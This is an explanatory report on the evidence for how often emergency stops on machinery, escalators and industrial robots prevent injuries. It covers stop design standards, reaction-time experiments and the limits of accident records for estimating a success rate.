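# How often emergency stops prevent machinery injuries: the evidence

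## What an emergency stop does and what counts as preventing an injury

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine in an emergency. It works only when a person operates it, by hand or with another part of the body. The most familiar form is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, but it can also be a rope along a conveyor, a bar in front of a pair of rollers or a foot pedal. Many kinds of industrial machines have emergency stops, and escalators have them at the top and bottom.

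Nobody seems to have published an overall rate at which emergency stops prevent injuries. The closest thing is a claim by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in a blog post, *ISO 13850*, that an emergency stop could have ended the danger from moving equipment in "many" of 312 fatal injuries in US manufacturing in 2013. ANSI gives no count behind "many", and the 312 appear to be all deaths in manufacturing, not only deaths at machines. Calculating a rate would require accident records to count the emergencies in which somebody pressed a stop or could have. It would also require a rule for deciding when pressing the stop helped, based on how a stop works and how long stopping takes.

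### From the button to the standstill

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the design rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850. The third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is still in force, although ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025. It covers most machinery but excludes hand-held and hand-operated machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

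On an electrical machine, pressing the button forces a pair of contacts apart and opens a circuit. The first edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) called for a direct mechanical action, so in an electrical stop the movement of the button itself separates the contacts, without relying on a spring. The open circuit typically releases the contactors, the heavy switches that feed the motor, and the motor loses power. On other machines, the stop may disengage a clutch or block the fluid that drives a hydraulic ram.

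Designers can make an emergency stop remove power in two ways. A category 0 stop cuts power at once, and the machine coasts to rest unless something brakes it. A category 1 stop keeps the power on long enough to slow the machine under control, then cuts it. Cutting power immediately is not always safer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the extreme example of a walking two-legged robot, which would fall over if it lost power, so its emergency stop commands a controlled standing halt instead. An emergency stop on an escalator takes effect immediately, and the jolt can injure riders. For ordinary halts in the 1980s, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), according to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of who may halt a running system and when.

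An emergency stop button latches when pressed, and the stop command holds until a person deliberately releases the button. ISO forbids any design in which the release restarts the machine, so starting again takes a separate command. ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first having to think through what the stop will do. The designer must therefore make sure that stopping the machine at any moment creates no new hazard.

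### How it differs from guards, interlocks and lockout

Most machine protection works whether or not anyone has noticed a danger. A guard is a physical barrier that keeps people away from moving parts. An interlock stops the machine, or keeps it from starting, while a guard or door is open. An automatic stop is triggered by a sensor or the victim's own movement, without anyone deciding to stop the machine, as when a hand breaks a light beam in front of a press or a foot lands on a pressure-sensitive mat. A hold-to-run control keeps the machine going only while the operator holds it, so letting go stops the machine. Some presses have a two-handed version, which also keeps both the operator's hands out of the danger area.

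Lockout means disconnecting a machine from its energy sources and locking them off before anyone works inside it. ISO notes that the emergency stop function does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A latched emergency stop also keeps the machine from starting, but anyone can release the button, including a colleague who does not know that somebody is inside.

In *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) classes emergency stops as "complementary equipment" rather than safeguarding, because they neither detect nor prevent a person's exposure to a hazard. Etherton's 1987 handbook chapter, *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls at Industrial Machine Work Stations*, places them last in a sequence. Barriers and distance keep people away from the hazard, controls such as light beams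 respond if someone gets in anyway, and the emergency stop is for when both have failed. Etherton also warns that people may take safeguards off after an emergency stop, so the restart sequence should make sure the safeguards are back in place.

ISO's position has stayed much the same, though the wording has changed. In 1996 ISO wanted the emergency stop designed as a "backup measure", for instance in case something else failed. The 2015 edition calls it a "complementary protective measure" and keeps the rule that it "shall not be applied as a substitute for safeguarding measures". If designers follow the rule, people use the button mostly when some other protection has already failed or was never there. A poor record in those cases would not show that the button is badly made, and it would not be comparable with the record of a guard, which protects people during normal operation.

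### The timing condition

Whether a press can prevent an injury comes down to a comparison of two times. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, worked this out for people standing next to industrial robots. The person has to perceive the movement and recognise it as dangerous, decide to press, and move a hand to the button. All of this must happen before the arm has crossed the gap between them. Their model stops at the press. Machines do not halt instantly, so the run-down time, during which a machine keeps moving after someone has operated its stop, belongs in the sum as well:

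Time needed = noticing + deciding + reaching + run-down

Time available = distance to the hazard ÷ speed of approach

A stop prevents the injury only if the time needed is less than the time available. (Helander and colleagues print the second formula upside down, as speed over distance, but the meaning is clear.)

Suppose a person's face is 25 cm from a robot arm when the arm starts to move the wrong way. For the person's reaction time, Helander and colleagues cite an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. The subjects pressed a button on a teach pendant, a hand-held control for programming a robot at close range. They expected the arm to rise, but it came towards them instead. On average, they hit the stop 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move. A slow press, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds. Suppose the arm then takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, a figure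 chosen only for this example. The two speeds in the table are limits that different safety bodies recommended in the 1980s for robots with a person close by.

| Arm speed | Time available | Time needed, average press | Time needed, slow press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 1.79 s | 0.73 s (in time) | 1.62 s (in time) |
| 25 cm/s | 1.00 s | 0.73 s (in time) | 1.62 s (too late) |

At the higher speed, the same button on the same robot works for a person with average reactions but not for someone with slow ones. So even for one machine, effectiveness has to be given as the proportion of people for whom the stop works. That proportion depends on the speed of the arm, the distance and how much people's reactions vary.

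Run-down can also determine whether the robot hits the worker. Sugimoto and colleagues suggested that a worker programming the robot might have their face 20 to 30 cm away from it. At 14 cm/s, the arm travels 19.8 cm before a slow press, which leaves 2 mm of clearance for a face 20 cm away. With 0.2 seconds of run-down, the arm moves another 1.4 cm and makes contact. The lower limit looked safe for any operator who tried to stop the robot only because that calculation left out run-down.

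The condition is slightly too strict, because a machine that brakes steadily covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. A stop that narrowly fails the condition may still halt the moving part before it reaches the person, or slow it enough to cause a bruise rather than a broken bone. The condition is also too generous, because it assumes that somebody presses the stop. Helander and colleagues treat the risk as the probability that the person responds too late plus the probability that they mistake a dangerous movement for a harmless one and never respond.

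### Four outcomes

Official definitions tend to fold prevention and damage limitation together. ISO defines the emergency stop by its purpose of averting hazards as they arise or reducing those that already exist. CDC's *Machine Safety in the Workplace*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, likewise describes safeguards as things that prevent an injury or lessen its severity. That is reasonable for a designer, who wants both. Anyone counting successes has to keep them apart, and four outcomes are enough for the purpose:

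- Injury prevented: the machine stops before it hurts anyone, and it would have hurt someone otherwise.
- Injury made less severe: the machine hurts someone but stops before it has done all the harm it would have done.
- Trapped person's exposure ended: the machine has hold of a person or their clothing and the stop ends the pull, but nothing shows that this changed the injury.
- No effect: the harm runs its full course, because the press came too late or never came.

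Every outcome except the last depends on a guess about what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button. The guess is hardest when someone presses it before any contact. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in February 2024 in which a dancer moved beside a robot arm while a second person watched with a hand over the red button. The watcher pressed it when the arm came close to the dancer's left thigh, and an audience member remarked that it had been very close. The press prevented an injury only if the arm would otherwise have struck the dancer, and no observer could tell whether it would have. The watcher reported worrying about having cut short a dance that was going well.

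An emergency stop pressed after first contact may be too late to prevent an injury but can still make it less severe. Suppose a worker's glove catches between two rollers, and a coworker a few steps away sees it and hits the stop. This is a caught-in injury, in which a moving part grips a person or their clothing and pulls them in. The rollers may have crushed the fingers before the coworker could turn round. If they are still drawing in the forearm, stopping them limits the injury, and the time left to do so depends on the length of arm still outside and the speed of the rollers. If the rollers had already drawn in as much as they could, the stop may only end the exposure and let rescuers start work.

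Stopping the rollers also does not free the hand. ANSI lists trapping and entanglement among the hazards that remain after a machine is switched off. Some machines can reverse, and ISO allows reversal as part of an emergency stop but sets no rules for it. ISO does require that the stop not impair any function for releasing trapped people.

Three accidents in 2026 on escalators of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) illustrate the outcomes. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports one from June, in which loose clothing caught in the combs at the edge of the steps. Passers-by pressed the emergency stop, and fire crews freed the person unhurt. The press ended the person's exposure. It also prevented an injury if the escalator would otherwise have kept pulling, which is likely, but the fire department's short account does not establish it. When the evidence leaves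 this open, it is safer to record only that the stop ended the exposure.

The second took place in July at Davis station in Somerville. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), a rider fell backwards, the rider's clothing got stuck at the bottom, and the person ahead hit the stop. The MBTA attributed the rider's hand injury to the fall. Pressing the stop after the clothing caught could not have prevented an injury from the fall, so this case also counts as exposure ended.

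The same escalator had trapped a man in February. According to Perez, he fell at the bottom shortly before five in the morning, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about a dozen people walked past and that the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall, and the man died ten days later. In July, the escalator was stopped within about two minutes, and the injury was a hurt hand. The faster stop probably mattered a great deal, but a shirt around the throat is also a more dangerous way to be trapped.

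When the employee pressed the emergency stop in February, it ended the man's exposure but did not save him. Pressing it earlier might have made the injury less severe. A bystander could have reached the button in seconds, so there was probably more than enough time to do so, at least in the first minutes.

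## What accident records can and cannot show about how often stops work

Accident records are a poor guide to how often emergency stops prevent injuries, because most successes never get into them. An employer fills in an injury form when somebody gets hurt. If a worker's sleeve catches in a machine, a colleague hits the stop and the worker pulls free with a torn cuff, there is no injury to report. A near miss like this is recorded only if somebody chooses to report it. The June escalator accident in Cambridge presumably became public because fire crews had to free the rider. If the rider's clothing had come loose as soon as the steps stopped, probably nobody outside the station would have heard about it.

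### The missing count of emergencies

In an invented example, factory machines with emergency stops catch people's clothing 100 times over ten years. In 60 cases somebody presses the stop in time and nobody gets hurt. In the other 40 somebody presses it too late or nobody presses it, and the employers record 40 injuries. The injury file contains only those 40 cases, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the stops never worked, when they prevented injury in 60% of the entanglements.

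Reading the 40 reports more closely does not help. If N is the number of emergencies and p is the share in which the stop prevents an injury, then:

Recorded injuries = N × (1 − p)

The file supplies only the left-hand side, and there are two unknowns on the right. Forty injuries are compatible with a useless stop and with an excellent one:

| Emergencies (N) | Injuries prevented | Injuries recorded | Success rate (p) |
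|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% |

Adding near-miss reports to accident records is of limited help. Suppose emergency stops prevent 60 injuries and fail to prevent 40, and workers report one in twenty of the near misses. The records then contain 3 successes and 40 injuries, for an apparent success rate of 7%. If a safety campaign doubles the reporting to one in ten, the apparent rate rises to 13%, although the button works no better than before. To correct for this, the analyst would have to know what fraction of near misses workers report, which is about as hard to find out as the number of emergencies. Series of wood chipper deaths and counts of fishing winch injuries lack the same information.

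Accident records can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is, because they don't show how often people use it. Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2008) reviewed 592 US accidents, with 624 deaths, in which lockout would have been relevant. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* (Chinniah, 2015) reports that nobody had attempted lockout in 70% of these accidents, and that in only 6.4% had somebody attempted it and died anyway through human error or mechanical failure. Chinniah takes the 6.4% as a sign that lockout works when people use it properly. It probably does, but the inference depends on how often people lock out. If they do it on nine jobs in ten, 6.4% is far lower than one would expect from a procedure with no effect, but if they do it on one job in fifteen, 6.4% is about what one would expect.

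Accident records can still support narrower claims. A good investigation can establish why one person got hurt, and a single well-described case is enough to prove that a kind of failure is possible.

### Deaths and serious injuries in Quebec

Chinniah's own study is one of the more detailed on machinery accidents. It covers 106 investigation reports on accidents with moving parts in Quebec's manufacturing and processing industries between 1990 and 2011. Seventy-five of the accidents were fatal, and 31 caused serious injuries such as amputations. Conveyors and saws accounted for 32 of the 106.

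The reports come from the province's workplace safety regulator, now called CNESST, and can be thorough. Jocelyn (2017), in a doctoral thesis on machinery risk, describes a 44-page report that covers how the company organised its work, what the victim was doing and how the accident happened. An investigator writing at that length could easily record whether anyone tried to use an emergency stop.

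Chinniah names eleven main causes, in this order:

1. easy access to moving parts
2. lack of safeguarding
3. absence of lockout procedures
4. inexperienced workers
5. bypassed safeguards
6. lack of risk assessment
7. lack of supervision
8. poor machine design
9. unsafe working methods
10. no clear instructions on how to intervene safely
11. modifications to machines and their control systems

The list does not include a missing, unreachable or unused emergency stop. The closest fault appears in a later paper, *Practices and needs of machinery designers and manufacturers in safety of machinery* (2021), in which Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues revisit the design faults behind the 106 accidents and include control panels placed in dangerous areas. Such a panel may well carry the emergency stop, but they do not discuss that.

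Stops may still have made a difference in these accidents. Investigators mostly ask why a person could touch a moving part at all, which depends on conditions before the emergency began. They therefore count a missing guard as a cause, but usually not a stop that a colleague pressed two seconds too late, even if pressing it sooner would have saved the victim. A more recent Quebec report, CNESST's *Rapport d'enquête* on an accident with a powered clamp, has a section on ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard. Its two stated causes, however, are an inspection method that exposed the worker to the clamp while it still had power, and a control button so poorly shielded that the clamp could start unintentionally. A tally of causes across such reports would omit whatever the investigators had learned about the emergency stop.

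Chinniah's series also overrepresents severe accidents. Its 106 cases amount to about five a year, whereas in 2005 the regulator put Quebec's machinery accidents, across all industries, at around 13,500 a year, with 20 deaths. Deaths make up 71% of the series but roughly 0.15% of machinery accidents. If a stop turns a likely death into a broken wrist, the accident probably drops out of the series, so the cases in which stops did the most good are the ones most likely to be missing. Comparing one such series with another can't show a trend either. *Analysis of 139 serious and fatal machine accidents occurring in Quebec* (Giraud, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) has more cases from the five years 2011 to 2015 than Chinniah has from 22 years, and much of that difference must come from how each team selected its accidents.

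Chinniah's series therefore supports conclusions about why people were exposed to moving parts. It supports none about how often emergency stops work.

One older French series includes emergency stops in its figures. Charpentier (2005), whose results Chinniah summarises, reviewed 457 accidents with automated machinery over 20 years. Safeguards were absent in 32%, guards or safety devices such as light curtains were present in 45%, and "emergency stops, lockout procedures and other preventive measures" were present in 20%. The last category combines too many measures to show much about stops alone. The three shares total 97%, which suggests that Charpentier put each accident in only one category, so a machine with both a guard and a stop may have counted only as guarded.

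Even an exact figure for the share of accidents on machines with an emergency stop would need to be compared with the share of all such machines that have one. Suppose that exactly 20% of the accidents happened on machines with a stop. If 20% of all the machines had one, the accident rate would be the same with or without a stop. If 80% had one, the machines with stops would have one-sixteenth the accident rate of the others. Charpentier's 20% is consistent with either case, because nobody counted the machines that had no accidents.

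### When the control system is at fault

An emergency stop can also fail when someone presses it in time, because something behind the button does not work. The best evidence on how often control systems cause accidents comes from Poland. Dźwiarek (2004), in *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems*, sent a questionnaire to a random sample of factories, and 20% replied. Most of those were large or medium-sized, and the labour inspectorate added cases mainly from small ones, bringing the total to about 700 accidents from 1996 to 2002. Specialists checked the answers and found that 144 of the accidents arose from the operation of a machine, 54 of them because the control system did not work properly.

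These 54 accidents were unusually bad. Twenty-two of them (41%) ended in amputation or death, compared with 7 of the other 90 (8%).

In 58% of the 54 accidents, the control system had no safety function for the hazard. The missing function was most often one that checks that a guard is closed or detects a person in the danger zone. In another 26%, a safety-related part failed because the designers chose too low a reliability class or did not meet the requirements of the class they chose. Software errors accounted for 6%, poor resistance to problems such as power disturbances for 6%, and safety functions that did not cover every situation for 4%.

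Dźwiarek mentions machines that fail to stop when they should but gives no separate figure for them. An emergency stop that existed and failed cannot belong to the 58% with no safety function. That leaves about 23 accidents, or 16% of the 144, and those 23 also include failed interlocks, unexpected starts and wrong speeds. Emergency stops that failed when pressed therefore caused at most 16% of these machine accidents, and probably far fewer. This share of accidents cannot be turned into a failure rate per press, because if workers in these factories pressed stops successfully thousands of times, a handful of failures would mean the stops were very reliable.

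The percentage also depends on the denominator. Dźwiarek's 54 accidents are 38% of the machine accidents but only 8% of all 700. Gauthier and colleagues, citing this study among others, say control systems cause 8% to 20% of machinery accidents. Some of that spread may come from studies using different denominators.

A late or missing press of an emergency stop would fall under another of Dźwiarek's headings, inadequate response to a sudden event. All the accidents in the study involved some incorrect behaviour by a worker, but in most cases, according to Dźwiarek, an unpredictable situation created by the machine provoked it. The study does not count how many of these workers had a stop within reach, so it can support claims about faulty design but provides almost no evidence about workers pressing the stop too late.

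### Severe injury reports and robots

OSHA probably keeps the largest public collection of records on serious machine injuries. Since January 2015, employers have had to report every work-related amputation, in-patient hospital admission and loss of an eye. OSHA's *Severe Injury Reports* covers only workplaces under federal jurisdiction, so it omits the states that run their own safety programmes. The National Safety Council's *OSHA Severe Injury Reports* counts 9,034 reports in 2024, down from a peak of 11,156 in 2018. These totals include falls and other injuries that don't involve machines.

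The reporting threshold biases the severe injury file toward injuries in which the stop helped least. In the invented example, if somebody pressed the stop late in 10 of the 40 injuries, but early enough that the worker needed stitches at a clinic rather than an amputation, none of those 10 would reach the file. It would hold at most the other 30.

OSHA does not code whether anyone used an emergency stop. The codes in its *Severe Injury Report (SIR) Data* cover the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source. A separate OSHA collection, which covers ordinary recordable injuries as well as severe ones, has more detail. The *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2026) lists fields for the time of the accident, the days away from work and the total hours worked at the site that year, so an analyst can calculate injuries per hour worked. It lists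 no field for an emergency stop. Employers also answer open questions, including what the employee was doing just before the accident and what happened, but their answers show that someone pressed the stop only if they choose to mention it. If they don't, an analyst cannot tell whether nobody pressed the stop, the machine had none or the employer left it out.

Three recent studies of robot accidents test what researchers can extract from such text. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in 23, which mostly caused broken legs and feet. The researchers searched the narratives for patterns in the tasks, the mechanisms that set off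 the accidents and the contributing factors. Their abstract gives no figure for emergency stop use. In it, they recommend better guards, collision avoidance that can detect single limbs, and more structured and detailed narratives.

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal injuries at work by keyword and identified 41 deaths. Layne then read each narrative and coded the type of robot, whether it was stationary or mobile, whether it hit the person under its own power, whether the text mentioned an arm or a cage, and whether someone was doing maintenance. Layne did not code whether anyone tried to stop the robot.

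Layne's results also show how much such coding depends on who wrote the narrative and when. The narratives name the type of robot in 53% of the deaths from the first 13 years and in 91% of those from the last 13. The later narratives were more detailed, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave their writers more space from 2011. Layne therefore treats counts from the narratives as lower bounds. A count of stop presses from the same narratives would also be a lower bound, and it could rise over the years even if workers pressed stops no more often.

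Layne's background section describes the first robot death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979. An arm that fetched parts struck a worker, and the robot kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found him. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a robot can keep running after it hits someone because nobody knows to stop it.

The largest series of robot injuries also includes milder ones, so it is less biased towards the worst outcomes. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Reviewers used the narrative in each claim, which was one to three sentences long, to try to establish whether the robot was mobile, worked with people, stood in a cage and had its power on. They could not tell whether there was a cage in 55% of the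 claims, or whether the power was on in 33%. Since narratives this short often leave out whether the robot was running, they will rarely show whether anyone pressed an emergency stop, or when.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate their coding with an accident in which a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over the worker's hand. They coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, but their scheme has no category for the switch, the detail most relevant here.

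Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think that newer safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate rates. Injuries can fall because there are fewer emergencies (a smaller N in the formula above) or because protection is better once an emergency starts (a larger p). We cannot tell from the claims how much each contributed to the decline, or how much of it was due to emergency stops.

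### Records that could give a rate

The cheapest improvement would be to log every use of the emergency stop. Many machines have electronic controllers that could record when the stop was pressed and when the machine came to rest, which would also give a measured run-down time. OSHA's injury forms already ask for the time of the accident. An investigator could compare that time with the log to see whether anyone had pressed the stop and, as far as the clocks and reported times are accurate, how soon. This would separate recorded injuries where someone pressed the stop late from those where no one pressed it, which call for different remedies.

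A log alone would still not give a success rate, because people also press stops to test them, to halt a machine at the end of a shift, or out of caution, as the watcher in the dance workshop may have done. Suppose the log in the invented example holds 300 presses: 60 in time, 15 late and 225 with no emergency. Someone would have to sort them, perhaps by taking a random sample, interviewing the people involved the same day and checking camera footage where it exists. The log would also lack the 25 emergencies in which nobody pressed a stop, which would have to come from injury and near-miss reports.

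Some companies keep records that go beyond the official minimum. *Equipment failures and their contribution to industrial incidents and accidents* (2016) uses the database of one pulp and paper company and links 272 of 773 accidental events to equipment failures. Adding a few questions about the emergency stop to such a database would take little effort: whether there was one, who pressed it, and what moved afterwards. Under-reporting would remain a problem. Suresh and colleagues point out that workers may not claim compensation even for real injuries, for fear of retaliation or of losing work time. Workers have even less reason to report a near miss, which brings no compensation.

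Comparing similar machines with and without emergency stops would avoid the need to count emergencies. If people get into trouble equally often on both, then:

Share of injuries prevented = 1 − (injury rate with stop ÷ injury rate without stop)

Suppose the invented example also included a matching group of factories without stops, where 100 entanglements all ended in injury. Injury records alone would then give the correct 60% (1 − 40/100). The comparison would also remove the need to guess what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button.

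Researchers have made comparisons of this kind for other features. The International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia (2011) describes a one-year study of fodder-cutting machines in nine villages in northern India. There were 5.1 non-minor injuries per thousand hand-driven cutters and 8.6 per thousand motor- or tractor-driven cutters of otherwise the same design. The comparison is fair per machine, but perhaps not per hour or per tonne of fodder, because people may use powered cutters differently. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes a trial with a stronger design, in which 14 hospitals adopted a needle-disposal container with added safety features and 14 others carried on as before.

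Such a trial would be harder for emergency stops. Standards call for them on most machinery, so machines without one are likely to be old and also lack guards. It would be more practical and easier to defend ethically to test an addition, such as a second button or a rope along a conveyor, by installing it first at randomly chosen plants.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose a type of machine injures two people a year per thousand machines, and the added stop would prevent 60% of those injuries. With 1,000 machines in each group, five years would produce about 10 injuries in the group without the added stop and 4 in the group with it. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

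## How quickly people notice danger and react

Accident records leave out how long people take to see that a machine is doing something dangerous and operate its emergency stop, but experiments can measure this. People who are watching a machine and expecting trouble usually respond within about 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. They are slower if they have other work to do or have waited a long time, and they take about two seconds just to notice some movements. Nobody seems to have measured how much a real fright adds to these times.

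### Perception, decision and movement

The human part of the first section's timing condition is the time a person takes to notice the danger, decide what to do and reach the emergency stop. Helander and colleagues model each of these stages separately. Their paper draws on a longer, more detailed report, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, which Helander and Karwan (1987) wrote for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

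Perception time (Tp) depends on how easy the movement is to make out:

Tp = I + K × e^−(λ − δ)

In the formula, λ is how perceptible the movement is, and δ is the lowest λ at which a person can perceive it. With the paper's example values, perception takes 300 milliseconds for a barely perceptible movement and approaches 50 milliseconds for an obvious one. λ depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and the demands of the person's main task. For someone with their back to the robot, λ is below δ, so the formula gives no perception time.

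The other two stages are simpler. Helander and Karwan treat decision time as constant for each person, though it varies between people, because the only choice is whether to press the button. The hand's travel time depends on the button's distance and size. Helander and Karwan had not yet measured the weights that make up λ, so their model can guide experiments but cannot predict how long a particular worker will take.

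### Deciding whether a movement is dangerous

People don't react to a danger they haven't recognized, and it is hard to tell whether a robot is dangerous even when it is standing still. Helander and Karwan cite Sugimoto and Kawaguchi's list of five reasons a robot may have stopped: someone pressed the emergency stop, someone paused it, it broke down, its program is waiting for a condition, or it has finished its work. Even experienced operators have trouble telling these apart, and a robot that is only waiting may move again without warning.

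Helander and colleagues model the judgement with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from similar-looking noise. The signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is a safe one. There are four possible results:

| | Person presses the stop | Person does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Movement is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
| Movement is safe | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

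The two kinds of movement overlap in appearance, so nobody can avoid both misses and false alarms entirely. A person has to set a criterion for how suspicious a movement must look before they press. The best criterion, β, depends on how common dangerous movements are and on what the two mistakes cost:

β = (safe movements ÷ dangerous movements) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The person should press the emergency stop when a dangerous movement is at least β times as likely as a safe one to look the way this one does. If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, β is about 1. If the average dangerous movement also looks two standard deviations more suspicious than the average safe one, the person catches 84% of the dangerous movements but also stops the robot on 16% of the safe ones.

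A rate of 160 needless stops in every 1,000 movements would be too high for any factory. Suppose a supervisor complains about each one, or restarting the robot is slow, so a false alarm is now ten times as bad for the operator. β rises to 10 and false alarms fall to 1.6%, but the operator now catches only 44% of the dangerous movements. Helander and colleagues explain the effect of pressure to "keep the line moving" in this way. The operator's eyesight and reflexes are unchanged, but more dangerous movements fall short of the criterion for stopping the robot.

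The same pressure probably also makes people press the stop button later. An arm looks more suspicious the further it strays, so an operator with a stricter criterion waits for it to stray further before pressing. The theory doesn't account for this delay because it treats each movement as something the operator judges from a single look.

Making the robot more reliable has the same effect on β as increasing the penalty for a false alarm. If dangerous movements become ten times rarer, β again rises from 1 to 10 and the operator misses a larger share of them. The robot is still safer overall because there are fewer dangerous movements to miss, but the emergency stop contributes less to that safety. Helander and Karwan add that people usually adjust their criterion less than is theoretically optimal, so the real shift may be smaller.

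Management can change the consequences of each kind of mistake through its instructions and feedback. Better lighting or training can make dangerous movements easier to tell from safe ones, which reduces both missed dangers and unnecessary stops. If the gap in the example grows from two standard deviations to four, even with β at 10 the person catches 92% of dangerous movements and stops the robot on only 0.5% of safe ones.

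### Reaction times beside a robot arm

Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a robot arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times, and it went past the target on three of those movements, chosen at random. The men had to hit a palm button when they saw the arm overrun. They had practised on two overruns beforehand.

| Arm speed | Reaction time (approximate) | Distance past the target |
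|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 400 ms | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster when the arm moved faster, presumably because the overrun was easier to see. As a result, tripling the speed increased the overrun by only about 80%. The overrun was roughly 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm travels in 0.16 seconds. One explanation is that the men could not detect the error until the arm was about 3.5 cm past the target, and then responded very quickly at any speed. If so, slowing the arm helps less than one might expect, because people take longer to notice a slow error.

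Sugimoto's experiment, the source of the first section's timing example, was closer to real programming work. The subjects operated the robot themselves, and it moved towards them as if they had pressed the wrong button. This mistake is realistic, since "pushing the wrong controls" was a common cause in a Swedish study of 15 robot accidents. According to Helander and Karwan, Sugimoto tested seven male students, three women and one older person.

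The average of 0.53 seconds and the slow reaction of 1.42 seconds imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. A symmetrical bell curve with that spread would put about one reaction in eight below zero, which is impossible, so the real distribution must have had a long tail of slow reactions. The table assumes a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, and leaves out run-down time. The percentages are rough because the data come from 11 people.

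| Arm speed | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s | Too late, face 20 cm away | Too late, face 30 cm away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | 7.4 cm | 19.9 cm | 4% | 1% |
| 25 cm/s | 13.3 cm | 35.5 cm | 18% | 7% |

A robot arm moving at 25 cm/s can hit the face of a person who reacts slowly from anywhere in the range of 20 to 30 cm away, which Sugimoto considered realistic. Helander and colleagues call the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary", and these figures suggest that it was also too high for a robot that relies on someone pressing a button to stop it.

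The two accounts of Sugimoto's experiment differ on how the subjects stopped the robot. In the conference paper they pushed a stop button, but in the NIOSH report they let go of a button they were already pressing. If the NIOSH report is right, the 0.53 seconds applies to a hold-to-run control, and anyone who had to find and press an emergency stop would have needed longer.

Beauchamp's 1989 thesis on unexpected robot movements, *A study of human performance*, reached a similar view of the speed limit. Beauchamp tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm travelled further before they stopped it when it moved faster, when their other task was more complex, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was as dim as 10 lux. Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended a maximum of 17 cm/s near robots without a dead-man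 switch, which stops the machine when the operator lets go.

Low speed also helps only if people keep their distance. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which leaves 0.42 seconds to react. At 14 cm/s, the median was 1.3 cm, which leaves 0.09 seconds, too little time for anyone to press a button. The slower arm gave the students less time because they stood so much closer to it. Helander and Karwan point out that the students knew they were in an experiment and may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe. Workers might therefore keep further away. At the factory Helander and Karwan visited, operators stood 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle when they reprogrammed the robot.

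### Age and divided attention

In most of these experiments the subjects had little to do except watch the robot, but workers usually approach a machine to do something else. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, tested how a second task affects reactions and whether it affects older people more. Nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 stood just outside the range of a medium-sized industrial robot and pressed a handheld button when it suddenly started. In some conditions they watched the robot, and in others they kept a hand on its arm. The second task was either to read numbers aloud from a screen or to add one to each digit before saying it.

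| Condition | Average, ages 64–75 | Average, ages 22–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Touching the robot, no other task | 0.21 s | 0.20 s |
| Touching, reading numbers | 0.30 s | 0.23 s |
| Touching, adding to digits | 0.44 s | 0.29 s |
| Watching the robot, no other task | 0.26 s | 0.24 s |
| Watching, reading numbers | 0.38 s | 0.31 s |

With nothing else to do, the older people were about as fast as the younger ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Doing the arithmetic added 0.23 seconds to the older group's average and 0.10 seconds to the younger group's. Three of the nine older people were as fast as the younger ones, and the other six were significantly slower.

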